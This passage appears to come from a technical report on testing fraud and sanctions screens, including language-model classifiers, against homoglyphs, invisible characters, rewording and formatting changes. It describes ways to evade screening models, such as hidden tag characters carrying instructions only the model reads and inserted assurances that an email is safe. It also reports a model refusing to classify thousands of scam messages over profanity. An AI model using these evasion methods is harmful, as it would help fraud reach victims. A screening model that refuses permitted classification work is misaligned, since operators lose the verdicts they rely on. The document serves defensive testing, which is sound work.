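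Large models still depend on tokenisers, so an unusual character splits a word into unfamiliar fragments and makes the text longer in tokens. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) measured this with the tokeniser of Falcon, an openly available language model. A limit of 512 tokens cut off the end of 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of texts with homoglyphs and 99.4% of texts with zero-width spaces. Those attacks changed nearly every token, far more than a fraudster would need to. Current models accept much longer inputs, but a screen that shortens emails to save money could lose a payment request at the end.

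### Character changes

In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) tested six language models on altered versions of 300 spam messages, using much the same changes as Salman and colleagues' test of phone apps. Most of the changes affected at most one character per word. The models received a short instruction and no examples.

The table shows the percentage of the 300 messages each model caught. The second column comes from a separate test on 5,000 honest messages.

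| Model | Honest messages flagged | Unaltered spam | Space inside a word | Homoglyphs | Invisible characters | Reordering characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek (236B) | 0.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 86.2 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 16.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 36.6 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 47.6 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
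| Llama-2 (70B) | 52.6 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

None of the changes lowered GPT-4's detection rate, but on average the three phone apps missed more than half of the messages with homoglyphs or invisible characters.

Invisible characters lowered DeepSeek's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points, so at least 9% of the messages it had previously caught got through. Salman and Basta suggest that its training data contained too few examples of invisible characters, but they did not test this explanation. The detection rate rose to 94.9% when they inserted random letters or replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, possibly because the model treated visible mistakes as a sign of spam.

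The steady results for Llama-2 and Mistral are weak evidence that they resist surface changes, because a model that flags a third or half of all legitimate messages will also catch most altered spam. Only GPT-4 and DeepSeek kept false positives below 1%, and only one of those two withstood every change.

GPT-4's figures also have an unexplained gap. It caught 85.7% of the 5,000 spam messages in the main test, but 98.7% of the 300 that the researchers drew from them at random. This 13-point difference is too large to be chance, since the standard error for 300 messages is about 2 points. The smaller Llama-2 model caught 52.4% in the main test and 94.9% in the smaller one. The researchers may have used different settings in the two tests, or the 300 messages may have been unusually easy. If they were easy, the smaller test probably understates the effect of surface changes on borderline messages.

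Mixtral's results were more convincing after fine-tuning. Once trained on labelled text messages, it flagged under 1% of honest messages and caught 98.7% of unaltered spam. Its lowest detection rate on altered spam was 97.4%, for messages containing homoglyphs.

### Rewording

Most recent studies of language models and fraud test rewording, which is not a surface change. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) took phishing emails that three models had all caught and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them in professional language with better grammar. They kept 189 rewritten versions.

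| Model | Honest emails flagged | Reworded phishing emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24 of 189 (12.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 8 of 189 (4.2%) |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 0 of 189 |

The legitimate emails came from a separate set of 170. Models that flagged more of them as phishing missed fewer of the reworded phishing emails. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Grok-3's perfect score may simply reflect a tendency to label emails as phishing.

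Rewording a phishing message to improve its grammar can make a model less likely to flag it, because poor grammar is a common sign of phishing. Changing "prize" to "pr1ze" can have the opposite effect, because odd spelling is also a common sign. A model's results on reworded text are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle homoglyphs (characters that look alike).

Earlier models also lost accuracy on reworded scams. In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite scams in a more neutral tone and tested 126 altered messages. When the prompt included ordinary scams as examples, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.79 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.69 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.69 to 0.68 for Claude 3 Haiku. Not all of the loss came from style, because some rewrites changed the offer. One replaced a 2% interest rate with a range of 2% to 8%.

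### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study seems to have tested GPT-5 or any later model on fraud messages with homoglyphs, invisible characters or broken-up words. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on scams as people had posted them. It missed 18.8% of these, but the study did not measure how many more it would miss if the text were altered. Hasan and colleagues found odd characters in only five of the emails in their data, all left behind by old email software. The models classified these emails correctly in 42 of 45 attempts, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle deliberate substitution.

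Capitals alone also appear to be untested in language-model fraud screens. Salman and Basta altered only spam, so they could not measure how many legitimate messages with typing errors or stray characters a model would flag. They also gave every model the same altered texts, and an attacker who kept adjusting a message until it passed might succeed more often. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a systematic review, lists robustness testing of detectors, including those based on language models, as future work.

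### The format of the screener's own prompt

Capitals, spaces and punctuation in the instruction can also change a language model's answers. One developer might write "Message:" before the text and "Answer:" after it, while another writes "MESSAGE -" and "ANSWER -". The two prompts mean the same thing, but the model receives different tokens.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, capitals and spacing in this way without changing the meaning. They gave several open models a range of tasks with a few worked examples in each prompt, and compared accuracy across formats:

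spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

The largest difference in accuracy between prompt formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A model with that difference could answer 80% of questions correctly in one format and 4% in another. This was the extreme case, but larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem. A format's success with one model also only weakly predicted its success with another, so an operator who switches models can't assume that the old prompt will still work well.

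Newer evidence suggests that the effect has shrunk in some models but not disappeared. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, and no single format was best for both. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-trained models on seven tasks with five prompt formats, and found across 140,000 replies that sensitivity differed sharply between models. Much of the difference in accuracy came from replies that the software could not read as valid answers, so it does not necessarily reflect worse judgement.

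If a fraud screen's software needs the label "SCAM" and the model replies with a paragraph of advice, the screen has no verdict to act on, even if the advice is right. Hasan and colleagues left such replies out of their analysis, but a working screen still has to pass the message, block it or send it to a person.

Fraud studies have compared prompts with different content, not the same prompt in different formats. Hasan and colleagues tested Grok-3 on 180 honest and 20 phishing emails, and its F1 score was 0.69 with a short instruction and 0.46 with a list of warning signs. GPT-4's accuracy in Salman and Basta's tests ranged from 87.4% to 97.6%, depending mainly on the examples and reasoning steps in the prompt. Operators should therefore test the whole prompt, but these results don't measure the effect of changing a capital letter or a colon.

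### Text that only the model reads

A language model may judge a different text from the one the recipient sees. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that, according to security researchers, several leading models read the invisible tag characters used in ASCII smuggling as ordinary text. A sender could use these characters to hide instructions, or to add harmless sentences that only the fraud screen would read.

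The mismatch can also mislead a human reviewer. If a model flags an email because of hidden text, a reviewer who opens it in an ordinary email program may see nothing suspicious and release it.

Hasan and colleagues added visible text to each of the 189 reworded phishing emails, using six versions of an instruction or false assurance that the email was safe. Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate fell from 12.7% to 2.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 4.2% to 1.1%. Only Grok-3 did worse, with its miss rate rising from zero to 1.6%. The added text seems to have made most of the emails look more suspicious. The researchers did not test hidden instructions, which might have a different effect.

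### Accuracy against cost and delay

Language models can make far fewer errors than older name-matching software. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a preliminary staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared four families of language models with common fuzzy-matching methods on names and addresses. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and raised detection by 11%.

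The language models' extra accuracy takes much more computing. Allen and Hatfield found that the models' computing performance was worse by a factor of more than 10,000. They expect cost, delay and request limits to rule out language models as the only screen for fast, high-volume work such as payments. They see more room for them in slower processes, such as opening accounts.

Accuracy on messages is less reliable. In Lu and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of scams and flagging 0.5% of honest texts. But the honest texts were casual conversations, and real bank alerts and delivery notices would probably cause more false positives. A version of Mistral fine-tuned to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the same conversations. GPT-5's commercial service refused to classify 6,149 of the 175,430 scams because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. If a fraud screen passes every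 message that gets no answer, each refusal becomes a false negative.

A model can also give different answers to the same message, because many systems choose each token partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of answering "scam", two runs will give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Operators can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable token, as Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did in *Scam Shield*. But the answer for a borderline message can still change after a small edit or a model update.

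*Scam Shield* also tested a faster arrangement, in which four older classifiers first classify each message and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is used only when they disagree. On a laptop, this cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds. Accuracy on reworded scams rose from 0.87 to 0.90.

Surface changes could still fool this arrangement. If an altered word makes all four older classifiers label a message "honest", the language model never receives it. Two of the four, a random forest and XGBoost, are the same types of classifier that almost stopped working under heavy character changes in Chiuseni and colleagues' test. *Scam Shield* tested only changes in wording, so it could not show whether this happens.

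Name screening has a similar weakness. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in finding duplicate entries across watchlists. Conventional matching software first proposes a pair of entries, and two language models then judge it independently, one of them told to look for reasons to doubt the match. If the models disagree, a person reviews the pair. But if a formatting difference stops the conventional software from proposing the pair, neither model compares the names.

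## How can a fraud screen be tested for this weakness?

An operator can measure how surface changes affect its own screen by submitting each text twice, once as written and once with a single change, and comparing the decisions. This is called an invariance test because the decision should not change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made such tests part of CheckList, a method and software tool for finding faults in language software. They took the idea from metamorphic testing, in which programmers check whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent, without needing to know the correct output for either.

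The tester doesn't need access to the screen's inner workings, so the method also works on software bought from a vendor. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. In tweets addressed to airlines, they swapped one letter with its neighbour, so that "thanks" became "thakns". The verdict changed in 5.6% of cases for Microsoft's service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. These results date from 2019 and concern a different task from fraud screening. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models.

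### Running the test

The tester starts with two sets of recent items, one of confirmed frauds and one of legitimate items. Both sets must keep their original characters, with no lowercasing or other cleaning. Most confirmed frauds are ones that the screen caught or a victim reported, so the results are weak evidence about frauds that nobody noticed.

Next, the tester writes a small program for each kind of change, such as converting the text to capitals, putting a space inside one word or replacing one letter with a homoglyph. Each program should make only one kind of change because two can partly cancel each other out, as spacing and look-alike symbols did for BERT in the 2022 comparison of text-message classifiers.

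Both versions then go through the whole production path, because an earlier step may remove the change before it reaches the model, and a later rule may override the model's result. For an email screen, the test input is a complete email with headers and markup, not just a clean string. For a name screen, the path includes the step that selects which names to compare. "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o.", which Apple's tool failed to match, would make a good test case.

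The tester should change only the text and keep everything else the same, including the sender, the amount and the account history. Testing on a copy of the live system is safer, because repeated test messages could damage a sender's reputation or end up in the filter's training data. If the screen uses a language model whose answers are partly random, the tester should also submit the unaltered text twice, because some decisions will differ between runs even when the text is the same.

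Finally, the tester compares the decisions and, where the screen provides them, the scores. If a fraud moves from "block" to "review", the screen has still flagged it, but a reviewer must spend time on it. The scores also show which frauds the screen only narrowly caught.

### Calculating the flip rate

Suppose a screen catches 920 of 1,000 confirmed frauds. The tester applies one change to all of them and gets these invented results:

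| | Caught after the change | Missed after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Missed before | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The flip rate is 46/920, or 5.0%. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 920) = 0.05 ± 0.014,

which runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. The overall detection rate falls by less, from 92.0% to 88.4%, because the change exposed ten frauds that the screen had missed before. An operator who looked only at the totals would underestimate how many caught frauds can escape.

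The interval assumes that the frauds are independent, which is often untrue. If 200 of the 920 messages came from one campaign and used the same template, they would probably all flip or all stay caught. The tester can keep one message from each template, or treat each campaign as a single unit when calculating the interval.

A fraudster can try several changes. If eight variants each had an independent 5% chance of escaping, at least one would escape 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), but real variants are correlated. The combined rate would be only 5% if the same 46 frauds escaped every time, and 40% if each variant let a different 46 escape. That range is too wide to be useful, so the tester should run all eight variants on every caught fraud and count the frauds that escape at least once. If 110 escaped, the attack success rate for someone who could try all eight variants would be 12%.

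The test should also apply the same changes to honest messages. Suppose the screen flags 100 of 10,000 honest messages, and converting them all to capitals makes it flag another 99. Only 1% of the honest messages that used to pass are now flagged, but the number of false positives has almost doubled.

### Searching for the most damaging change

Using a fixed set of changes makes results easy to compare, because the operator can run the same pairs after every software update and see whether the flip rate has risen. But the tester chooses the changes in advance and may not think of one that changes the classifier's decision. An automated search looks for such changes instead.

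An early method for neural networks was HotFlip, described by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. It requires full access to the model. The program calculates the gradient of the model's loss *J*, a measure of its error, with respect to each possible character at each position. It then estimates the effect of replacing character *a* with character *b* as

estimated change in *J* = ∂*J*/∂*x*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*a*),

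where *x*(*a*) and *x*(*b*) are the inputs that record whether each character is present at that position. A 100-character message with a 70-character alphabet has 6,900 possible single substitutions. Trying them all would take 6,900 runs of the model, but HotFlip estimates their effects from one run forwards and one backwards. It then searches for combinations that work well together.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a model that sorted news stories into four subjects. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, it fooled the model on more than 90% of the stories, even when the model had to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People sorting the same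 kinds of stories did almost as well on the altered versions, with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% on the originals.

An operator can use HotFlip to find something close to a worst case for its own neural network, but not for keyword rules, which have no gradient, or for a vendor's closed service. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) simulates an attacker with less access. Its benchmark, BODEGA, covers misinformation, not fraud. The attacker can see the classifier's decision, score and training data, but not its internal weights. BODEGA does not limit the number of queries, but records how many each attack uses.

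The benchmark gives each altered text a score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the attack changes the classifier's decision and 0 if it does not. Another language model estimates semantic similarity, and character similarity is the edit similarity used in name matching. An attack that changes the decision with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.99 scores 0.79 (1 × 0.80 × 0.99). An attack that rewrites the whole text scores close to zero, even if it changes the decision.

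The table compares DeepWordBug, which edits single characters, with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces whole words. The figures are averages over four classifiers.

| Task | Decisions changed by character edits | Queries per text | Decisions changed by word replacement | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news articles | 33% | 391 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | 26% | 27 | 72% | 76 |
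| Fact checking | 31% | 54 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours in social media threads | 19% | 236 | 62% | 860 |

Character edits worked less often but needed fewer queries, especially on short texts. Someone testing an email filter could make a few dozen attempts, though many screens would not show that person a score. An operator should therefore report attack success at several query limits, such as 1, 10 and 100, and decide which limit is realistic for its own screen. The operator also should not assume that a larger model will resist attacks better. In the fact-checking task, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, than against the much smaller BERT.

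BODEGA has gaps as a test of surface changes. Its scoring ignores differences in case and spacing, and its BERT model is uncased. Its character similarity score counts a homoglyph as one edit, the same as an obvious wrong letter, so it doesn't measure how noticeable the change is to a reader. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an example preserves the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring examples from one attack and found that 14 had changed the meaning substantially, in some cases by altering a name or number.

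### Checking what people notice

An altered message may pass the screen and still fail because the recipient finds it odd. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) proposed showing people a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and asking them which ones a computer had changed. The tester decides in advance what share of judges may identify an altered text before it counts as suspicious.

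Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a finer scale in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. They collected 3,715 ratings of short film reviews, from 1 for "very confident" that a person had written the text unaltered to 5 for "very confident" that a computer had altered it. Four automated attacks produced the altered versions, one by changing characters and three by replacing words.

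Judges gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the untouched ones. The share was 30% for the character attack, which could change up to half the words. Many judges evidently took the changes for ordinary typing errors. Of the 315 texts that three judges rated, only 43 received the same rating from all three.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found much more suspicion in an earlier survey, where people suspected 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals. That survey covered only word replacements and asked a yes-or-no question. If Tonni and colleagues had counted every rating above 1 as suspicion, 71% of altered reviews would have been counted as suspected, but so would 61% of untouched ones. The difference between the shares for altered and original texts is therefore more informative than either share alone.

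People's judgements of altered film reviews are only a rough guide to how they would read altered fraud messages. Victims may be more likely to notice misspellings in an email from a bank, where they expect better spelling, but less likely to notice them because, unlike the judges, they haven't been warned that some texts were altered. None of the attacks used homoglyphs or invisible characters, which should be harder for readers to notice. A fraud test could ask people what the sender wants them to do and how much money is involved, and then whether they find the message suspicious. Their answers would show whether the change preserved the meaning and whether it made the fraud less convincing.

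### How the rules of a test affect its result

Two testers can get very different results from the same model if they treat impossible inputs differently. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly, though it covers tables of financial data, not text. One of its four datasets contains Lending Club loan records, and the task is to predict which borrowers will default. In a valid record, the monthly instalment must follow from the loan amount, interest rate and term.

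Zeng and colleagues first let an attack change the numbers without enforcing the rules for a valid record, then discarded every record that broke a rule. This left an average, over three runs, of only 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction. They then ran the same attack with the same limit on the size of each change, but recalculated the instalment after every step and let the attacker alter only fields that a borrower could influence. This produced 2,832.3 valid records that changed the prediction. A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that the model was almost immune to the attack.

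Restricting the attacker had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments. The attack produced 93.7 successful records when it kept categories such as card type valid, but only 4.3 once it could no longer change fields outside the attacker's control. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this model relied mostly on information an attacker cannot change. The rules also affected which model looked best. In a separate attack on the payments data, a neural network ranked first of three when invalid records counted and last when they did not.

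The exact counts shouldn't be applied to text. Zeng and colleagues used three runs per setting and a tenth of each dataset, and they limited changes by size in standardised units, not by cost to a fraudster. But text screens have comparable rules. Suppose a payment system accepts only names of up to 70 basic Latin characters. A tester who substitutes homoglyphs and discards every rejected name may find almost no successful changes. A search restricted to permitted characters might find that removing a hyphen or adding a space works. A test report should therefore state which fields the attacker could edit, which characters the system accepted and how the tester handled invalid versions.

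### Tests by financial supervisors

Financial supervisors run a large-scale version of these tests on sanctions screens. According to AML Analytics (2026), a company that carries them out for regulators, every institution receives the same test data, runs it through its own screening system and uploads the results. The regulator sets the test, so a bank cannot choose names that its software handles well.

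The Central Bank of the UAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) covered 30 institutions. Control tests used names exactly as they appear on the sanctions list, and manipulated tests used names that a program had altered. The central bank gave each institution its own results privately and published global benchmarks. AML Analytics (2025) reports average scores from two rounds of tests with the South African Reserve Bank.

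Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also tested firms' screens. According to the banking association UK Finance, firms load a synthetic dataset into their systems for the test. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports the resulting rates.

| Test | Exact names (%) | Altered names (%) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 30 institutions, 2014 | 83.08 | 69.92 | 13.2 |
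| South Africa, 2017 | 93.29 | 89.19 | 4.1 |
| Global benchmark for names, July 2020 | 97.46 | 90.59 | 6.9 |
| Global benchmark for transactions, July 2020 | 96.26 | 91.82 | 4.4 |
| Britain, published 2026 | 90 | 75 | 15 |

If the altered British names were versions of the exact ones, the alterations stopped the systems from recognising at least a sixth of the names they recognised in exact form. However, A-Team Insight describes both rates as shares of alerts. If that description is literal, the rates leave out names that triggered no alert, and the real detection rates would be lower.

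The rows can't be used to rank the countries, because the tests may have used different names and changes. They also don't isolate the effect of surface changes. The UAE's central bank mentions "fat-finger" typing errors and missing words as ways to alter test data, and a missing word removes information. South Africa's improvement may be partly due to better software, since the share of institutions relying on manual methods fell from 20% to 3%. The institutions also knew from the first round what kind of test to expect. The company that published the scores sells the tests, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

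The results for exact names are in some ways more worrying, because these names should not need fuzzy matching. A-Team Insight reports that some British systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits, and that some long names exceeded character limits. Titles also lowered match scores. An invariance test that started only with names the system already caught would miss the excluded names, so testers also need to report the detection rate on unaltered names.

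Average scores can also hide faults in individual systems. In 2023, Latvia's central bank tested 45 screening systems at 22 institutions. Its *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024) reports that most were effective overall, but that every institution had deficiencies.

Many firms have little chance to discover such faults in ordinary operation. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of firms that screened their customers repeatedly had found no true match among them since 2022. Such a firm cannot tell from its alerts whether it has no sanctioned customers or its screen is missing them. Test names can show whether the screen misses matches, because the tester knows which names should trigger an alert.

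### Testing for harm to honest customers

The UAE's central bank found that some institutions had put high detection ahead of efficiency, and warned that staff dealing with too many false positives may overlook true matches. A test therefore also needs to include honest people whose names or writing habits resemble the changes fraudsters make.

Capitals and accents are the obvious cases to test. "José García" and "JOSE GARCIA" may be the same customer in two databases, but a case-sensitive comparison counts eight edits across 11 characters, a similarity of 0.27. Case folding raises it to 0.82, and removing the accents as well makes the names identical. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Sanctions Screening* gives a similar example, "Habimana" and "Habîmana", which match once the software removes the accent. In a payee check, the test should confirm that such pairs do not produce a warning. In a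 message screen, it should confirm that typing a whole message in capitals does not make an honest customer more likely to be sent for review.

The test should include real honest customers with accented names, not just altered versions of ordinary names, because these customers may differ from others in ways the screen also uses, such as country or length of credit history. Suppose a screen flags 60 of 2,000 honest customers with accented names (3%) and 200 of 20,000 without (1%). The tester then resubmits the same 2,000 customers with only the accents removed. If the number flagged falls from 60 to 24, the accents account for most of the difference, and better name handling should fix it. If it stays near 60, something else explains most of the difference, and the operator needs to find out what. CheckList includes fairness among the capabilities to test, but no published study seems to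 report how often fraud screens flag honest customers because of capitals or accents.

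## Does cleaning the text before classification solve the problem?

Cleaning solves part of the problem. It can remove invisible characters, convert unusual letter forms to standard ones and make case uniform before the text reaches the classifier. It is less effective against homoglyphs, digits substituted for letters and words that have been split up, and each step can also remove something an honest writer meant.

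### One word through seven steps

Suppose an email contains the word "payment" with six alterations: a capital "P", a Cyrillic "a", an empty bold tag, a zero-width space, a full-width "e" (a wide form of the letter used in East Asian typesetting) and an ordinary space before the "t". The email also uses quoted-printable, a standard encoding that writes unusual bytes as pairs of hexadecimal digits. Few senders would combine all of these, but the example includes a change for each cleaning step to handle.

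| Step | The word after the step |
|---|---|
| Source of the email | `P=D0=B0y<b></b>m=E2=80=8B=EF=BD=85n t` |
| 1. Decode the bytes | P⟨Cyrillic a⟩y⟨bold tag⟩m⟨zero-width space⟩⟨full-width e⟩n t |
| 2. Extract the visible text | P⟨Cyrillic a⟩ym⟨zero-width space⟩⟨full-width e⟩n t |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | P⟨Cyrillic a⟩ym⟨full-width e⟩n t |
| 4. Apply NFKC | P⟨Cyrillic a⟩ymen t |
| 5. Map look-alikes | Paymen t |
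| 6. Fold case | paymen t |
| 7. Repair spacing | payment |

Cleaning can fail if its steps run in the wrong order. In HTML, a zero-width space can be written as a numeric code made of ordinary characters, which becomes an invisible character only when software interprets the HTML. A screen that deletes invisible characters before that point will miss it.

Extracting the visible text takes more than deleting tags. The software should leave no gap when it removes a tag inside a word, but it needs to put a space between two table cells, or "Pay" and "now" become "Paynow". It should also leave out text that the sender has hidden with white letters or a font size of zero.

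### Invisible characters and three flags

Unicode marks many invisible characters with a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so developers do not have to compile a list by hand. The property covers zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and the tag characters from the Microsoft campaign. Deleting every character with this property would have restored "funding" in those emails.

It would also have damaged some honest text. The Welsh flag emoji is encoded as a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. The English and Scottish flags have similar sequences. If a screen deletes the tags, all three become the same black flag. If it treats any tag character as suspicious, it flags innocent messages, as Microsoft's first signature did. A screen can avoid both problems by recognising complete flag sequences and leaving them alone, while still deleting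 a tag character that stands between two ordinary letters.

Other invisible characters affect spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2025) gives a Persian example. A string of six letters means "names", but with an invisible "non-joiner" before the fifth letter it means "a letter". Writing "Sri Lanka" correctly in Sinhala requires a similar character. A screen for several languages can delete these characters between Latin letters and keep them in scripts that use them.

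Deleting control characters also fails when they reverse the displayed order of text, an attack tested in *Bad Characters*. If the stored letters are "yap" and a control character makes them appear as "pay", deleting that character leaves "yap". The software has to put the letters into their displayed order before it deletes the control character.

### What NFKC changes

NFKC, one of four normalisation forms in the Unicode standard, replaces special versions of a character with the ordinary one, then combines letters and accents where a single code point exists for the pair. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), NFKC splits the joined letters "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", turns superscript digits into normal ones, makes full-width and half-width forms uniform, and replaces a no-break space with an ordinary space.

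NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one. It converts different forms of the same abstract character to a standard form, but Unicode treats these two letters as different characters that look alike. NFKC also leaves all plain ASCII text unchanged, including "FREE", "pr1ze" and "p a y m e n t".

NFKC alone does not remove zero-width spaces, soft hyphens or tag characters. NFKC_Casefold applies the same replacements as NFKC, and also folds case and deletes characters that Unicode classes as ignorable. A developer who uses NFKC thinking it does all this will still pass the classifier a "funding" split by one of these characters. NFKC_Casefold would rejoin the word, but it also deletes the zero-width non-joiner used in Persian and the tag characters in the Welsh flag emoji.

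The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". In a loan offer, NFKC changes "1¼%" to "11⁄4%" because it writes out the fraction without adding a space before it. It also changes "10²" to "102". A fraud screen that extracts amounts or interest rates should therefore read them from the text before NFKC is applied.

### Look-alikes need a table

Software needs a table of lookalike characters to match the Cyrillic "a" with the Latin one. Unicode Technical Standard 39 provides a table with about 6,565 mappings, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Some of its mappings conflict with NFKC. For example, NFKC turns the long "ſ" of old printed books into "s", but the table matches it with "f", which it resembles more closely.

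The standard uses the table to compute a "skeleton" of each string. The software

1. puts the characters into their displayed order,
2. separates accents from letters,
3. deletes ignorable characters,
4. replaces each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, and
5. separates accents again.

Two strings *X* and *Y* count as confusable if

skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*).

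The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021) had no step for deleting ignorable characters. Software that still follows that version may treat "payment" with and without a zero-width space as different strings, unless another step removes the space. Skeletons can also change between versions, so operators who store them have to recompute them after an update.

A skeleton is meant for comparison and, according to the standard, is "not intended for display". The table replaces "m" with "rn", so the skeleton of "payment" is "payrnent". A keyword rule still works if it compares the skeleton of each incoming word with the skeleton of "payment", but "payrnent" would be an unfamiliar word to a trained classifier. The worked example avoids this by using a smaller table that changes foreign look-alikes into Latin letters and leaves Latin letters as they are.

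The full table can also merge words that honest people use. "Modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern", and the surnames Camey and Carney also share a skeleton. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes a software project that removed the "m" to "rn" mapping to reduce false positives.

The table only partly covers digits. It matches the digit "1" with a small "l", which connects "circ1e" with "circle". But "pr1ze" becomes "prlze", which still does not match "prize". A fraud screen needs its own rule that tries both "i" and "l", and it should apply the rule only to strings that also contain letters, so that it does not change amounts and account numbers. Even then, postcodes and order references need an exception.

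Look-alike mapping is riskier in messages that are not in English. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, looks exactly like the English "cop" and turns into it under the one-way table. One safeguard is to map only words that mix alphabets. To find them, the software takes the set of scripts in which each character can occur and looks for a script common to all of them. For "payment" with a Cyrillic "a", this gives

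{Latin} ∩ {Cyrillic} = ∅,

so the word is mixed. "Сор" is entirely Cyrillic and stays unchanged. The check should look at one word at a time, because a bilingual customer may quite reasonably write an English brand name in a Russian sentence.

This safeguard misses words that a fraudster can write entirely in Cyrillic, such as a look-alike of "scope". It also misses "Circ1e", because digits belong to every script. Flagging every word that has a look-alike in another alphabet would catch many legitimate strings, according to the standard. The Unicode Consortium says that judging which characters people will confuse "cannot be an exact science", partly because it depends on the font and the reader.

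### Capitals, accents and names

Besides converting text to lowercase, Unicode case folding turns "ß" into "ss". This makes "Straße" match "STRASSE", but it also merges "Maße" (dimensions) with "Masse" (mass).

Turkish needs special treatment because it has two versions of the letter "i", with and without a dot. Under the default case-folding rule, the surname "Işık" becomes "işık", but the same name in capitals, "IŞIK", becomes "işik". A payee check that requires identical strings would therefore reject the right person.

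Placing this step before or after case folding also involves a compromise. A capital "I" can pass for a small "l", so "biII" with two capital "I"s looks like "bill". The full look-alike table detects this only if case folding comes later, which is why the project that paultendo describes uses that order. But the same order turns a legitimate "INVOICE" into "lnvolce", which no longer matches "invoice". A screen can avoid the choice by comparing both versions, but this requires more processing and produces more accidental matches.

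NFKC keeps accents, so a screen that needs to match "José" with "Jose" has to remove them in a separate step. This also loses information. "Peña" and "Pena" are different surnames but become identical, and Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus). Removing accents also turns "Müller" into "Muller", but many Germans write "Mueller" when they leave out the umlaut, so the two spellings still don't match.

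For names, it is safer to use the cleaned form to find possible matches and the original form to judge them. A sanctions screen can retrieve both "Peña" and "Pena" and give the exact spelling a higher score. If it stored only the cleaned form, nobody could tell the two spellings apart later.

### Repairing spaces

After case folding, the example still reads "paymen t". A simple rule joins two neighbouring strings if the result is a known word and at least one of the parts is not. "Paymen" is not a word, so the rule restores "payment". It does not help with "in voice", because both parts are ordinary words. Joining them anyway would turn a legitimate phrase such as "a change in voice" into "a change invoice".

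Missing spaces require the opposite repair. A common method chooses the division with the highest product of word probabilities:

*P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂) × …

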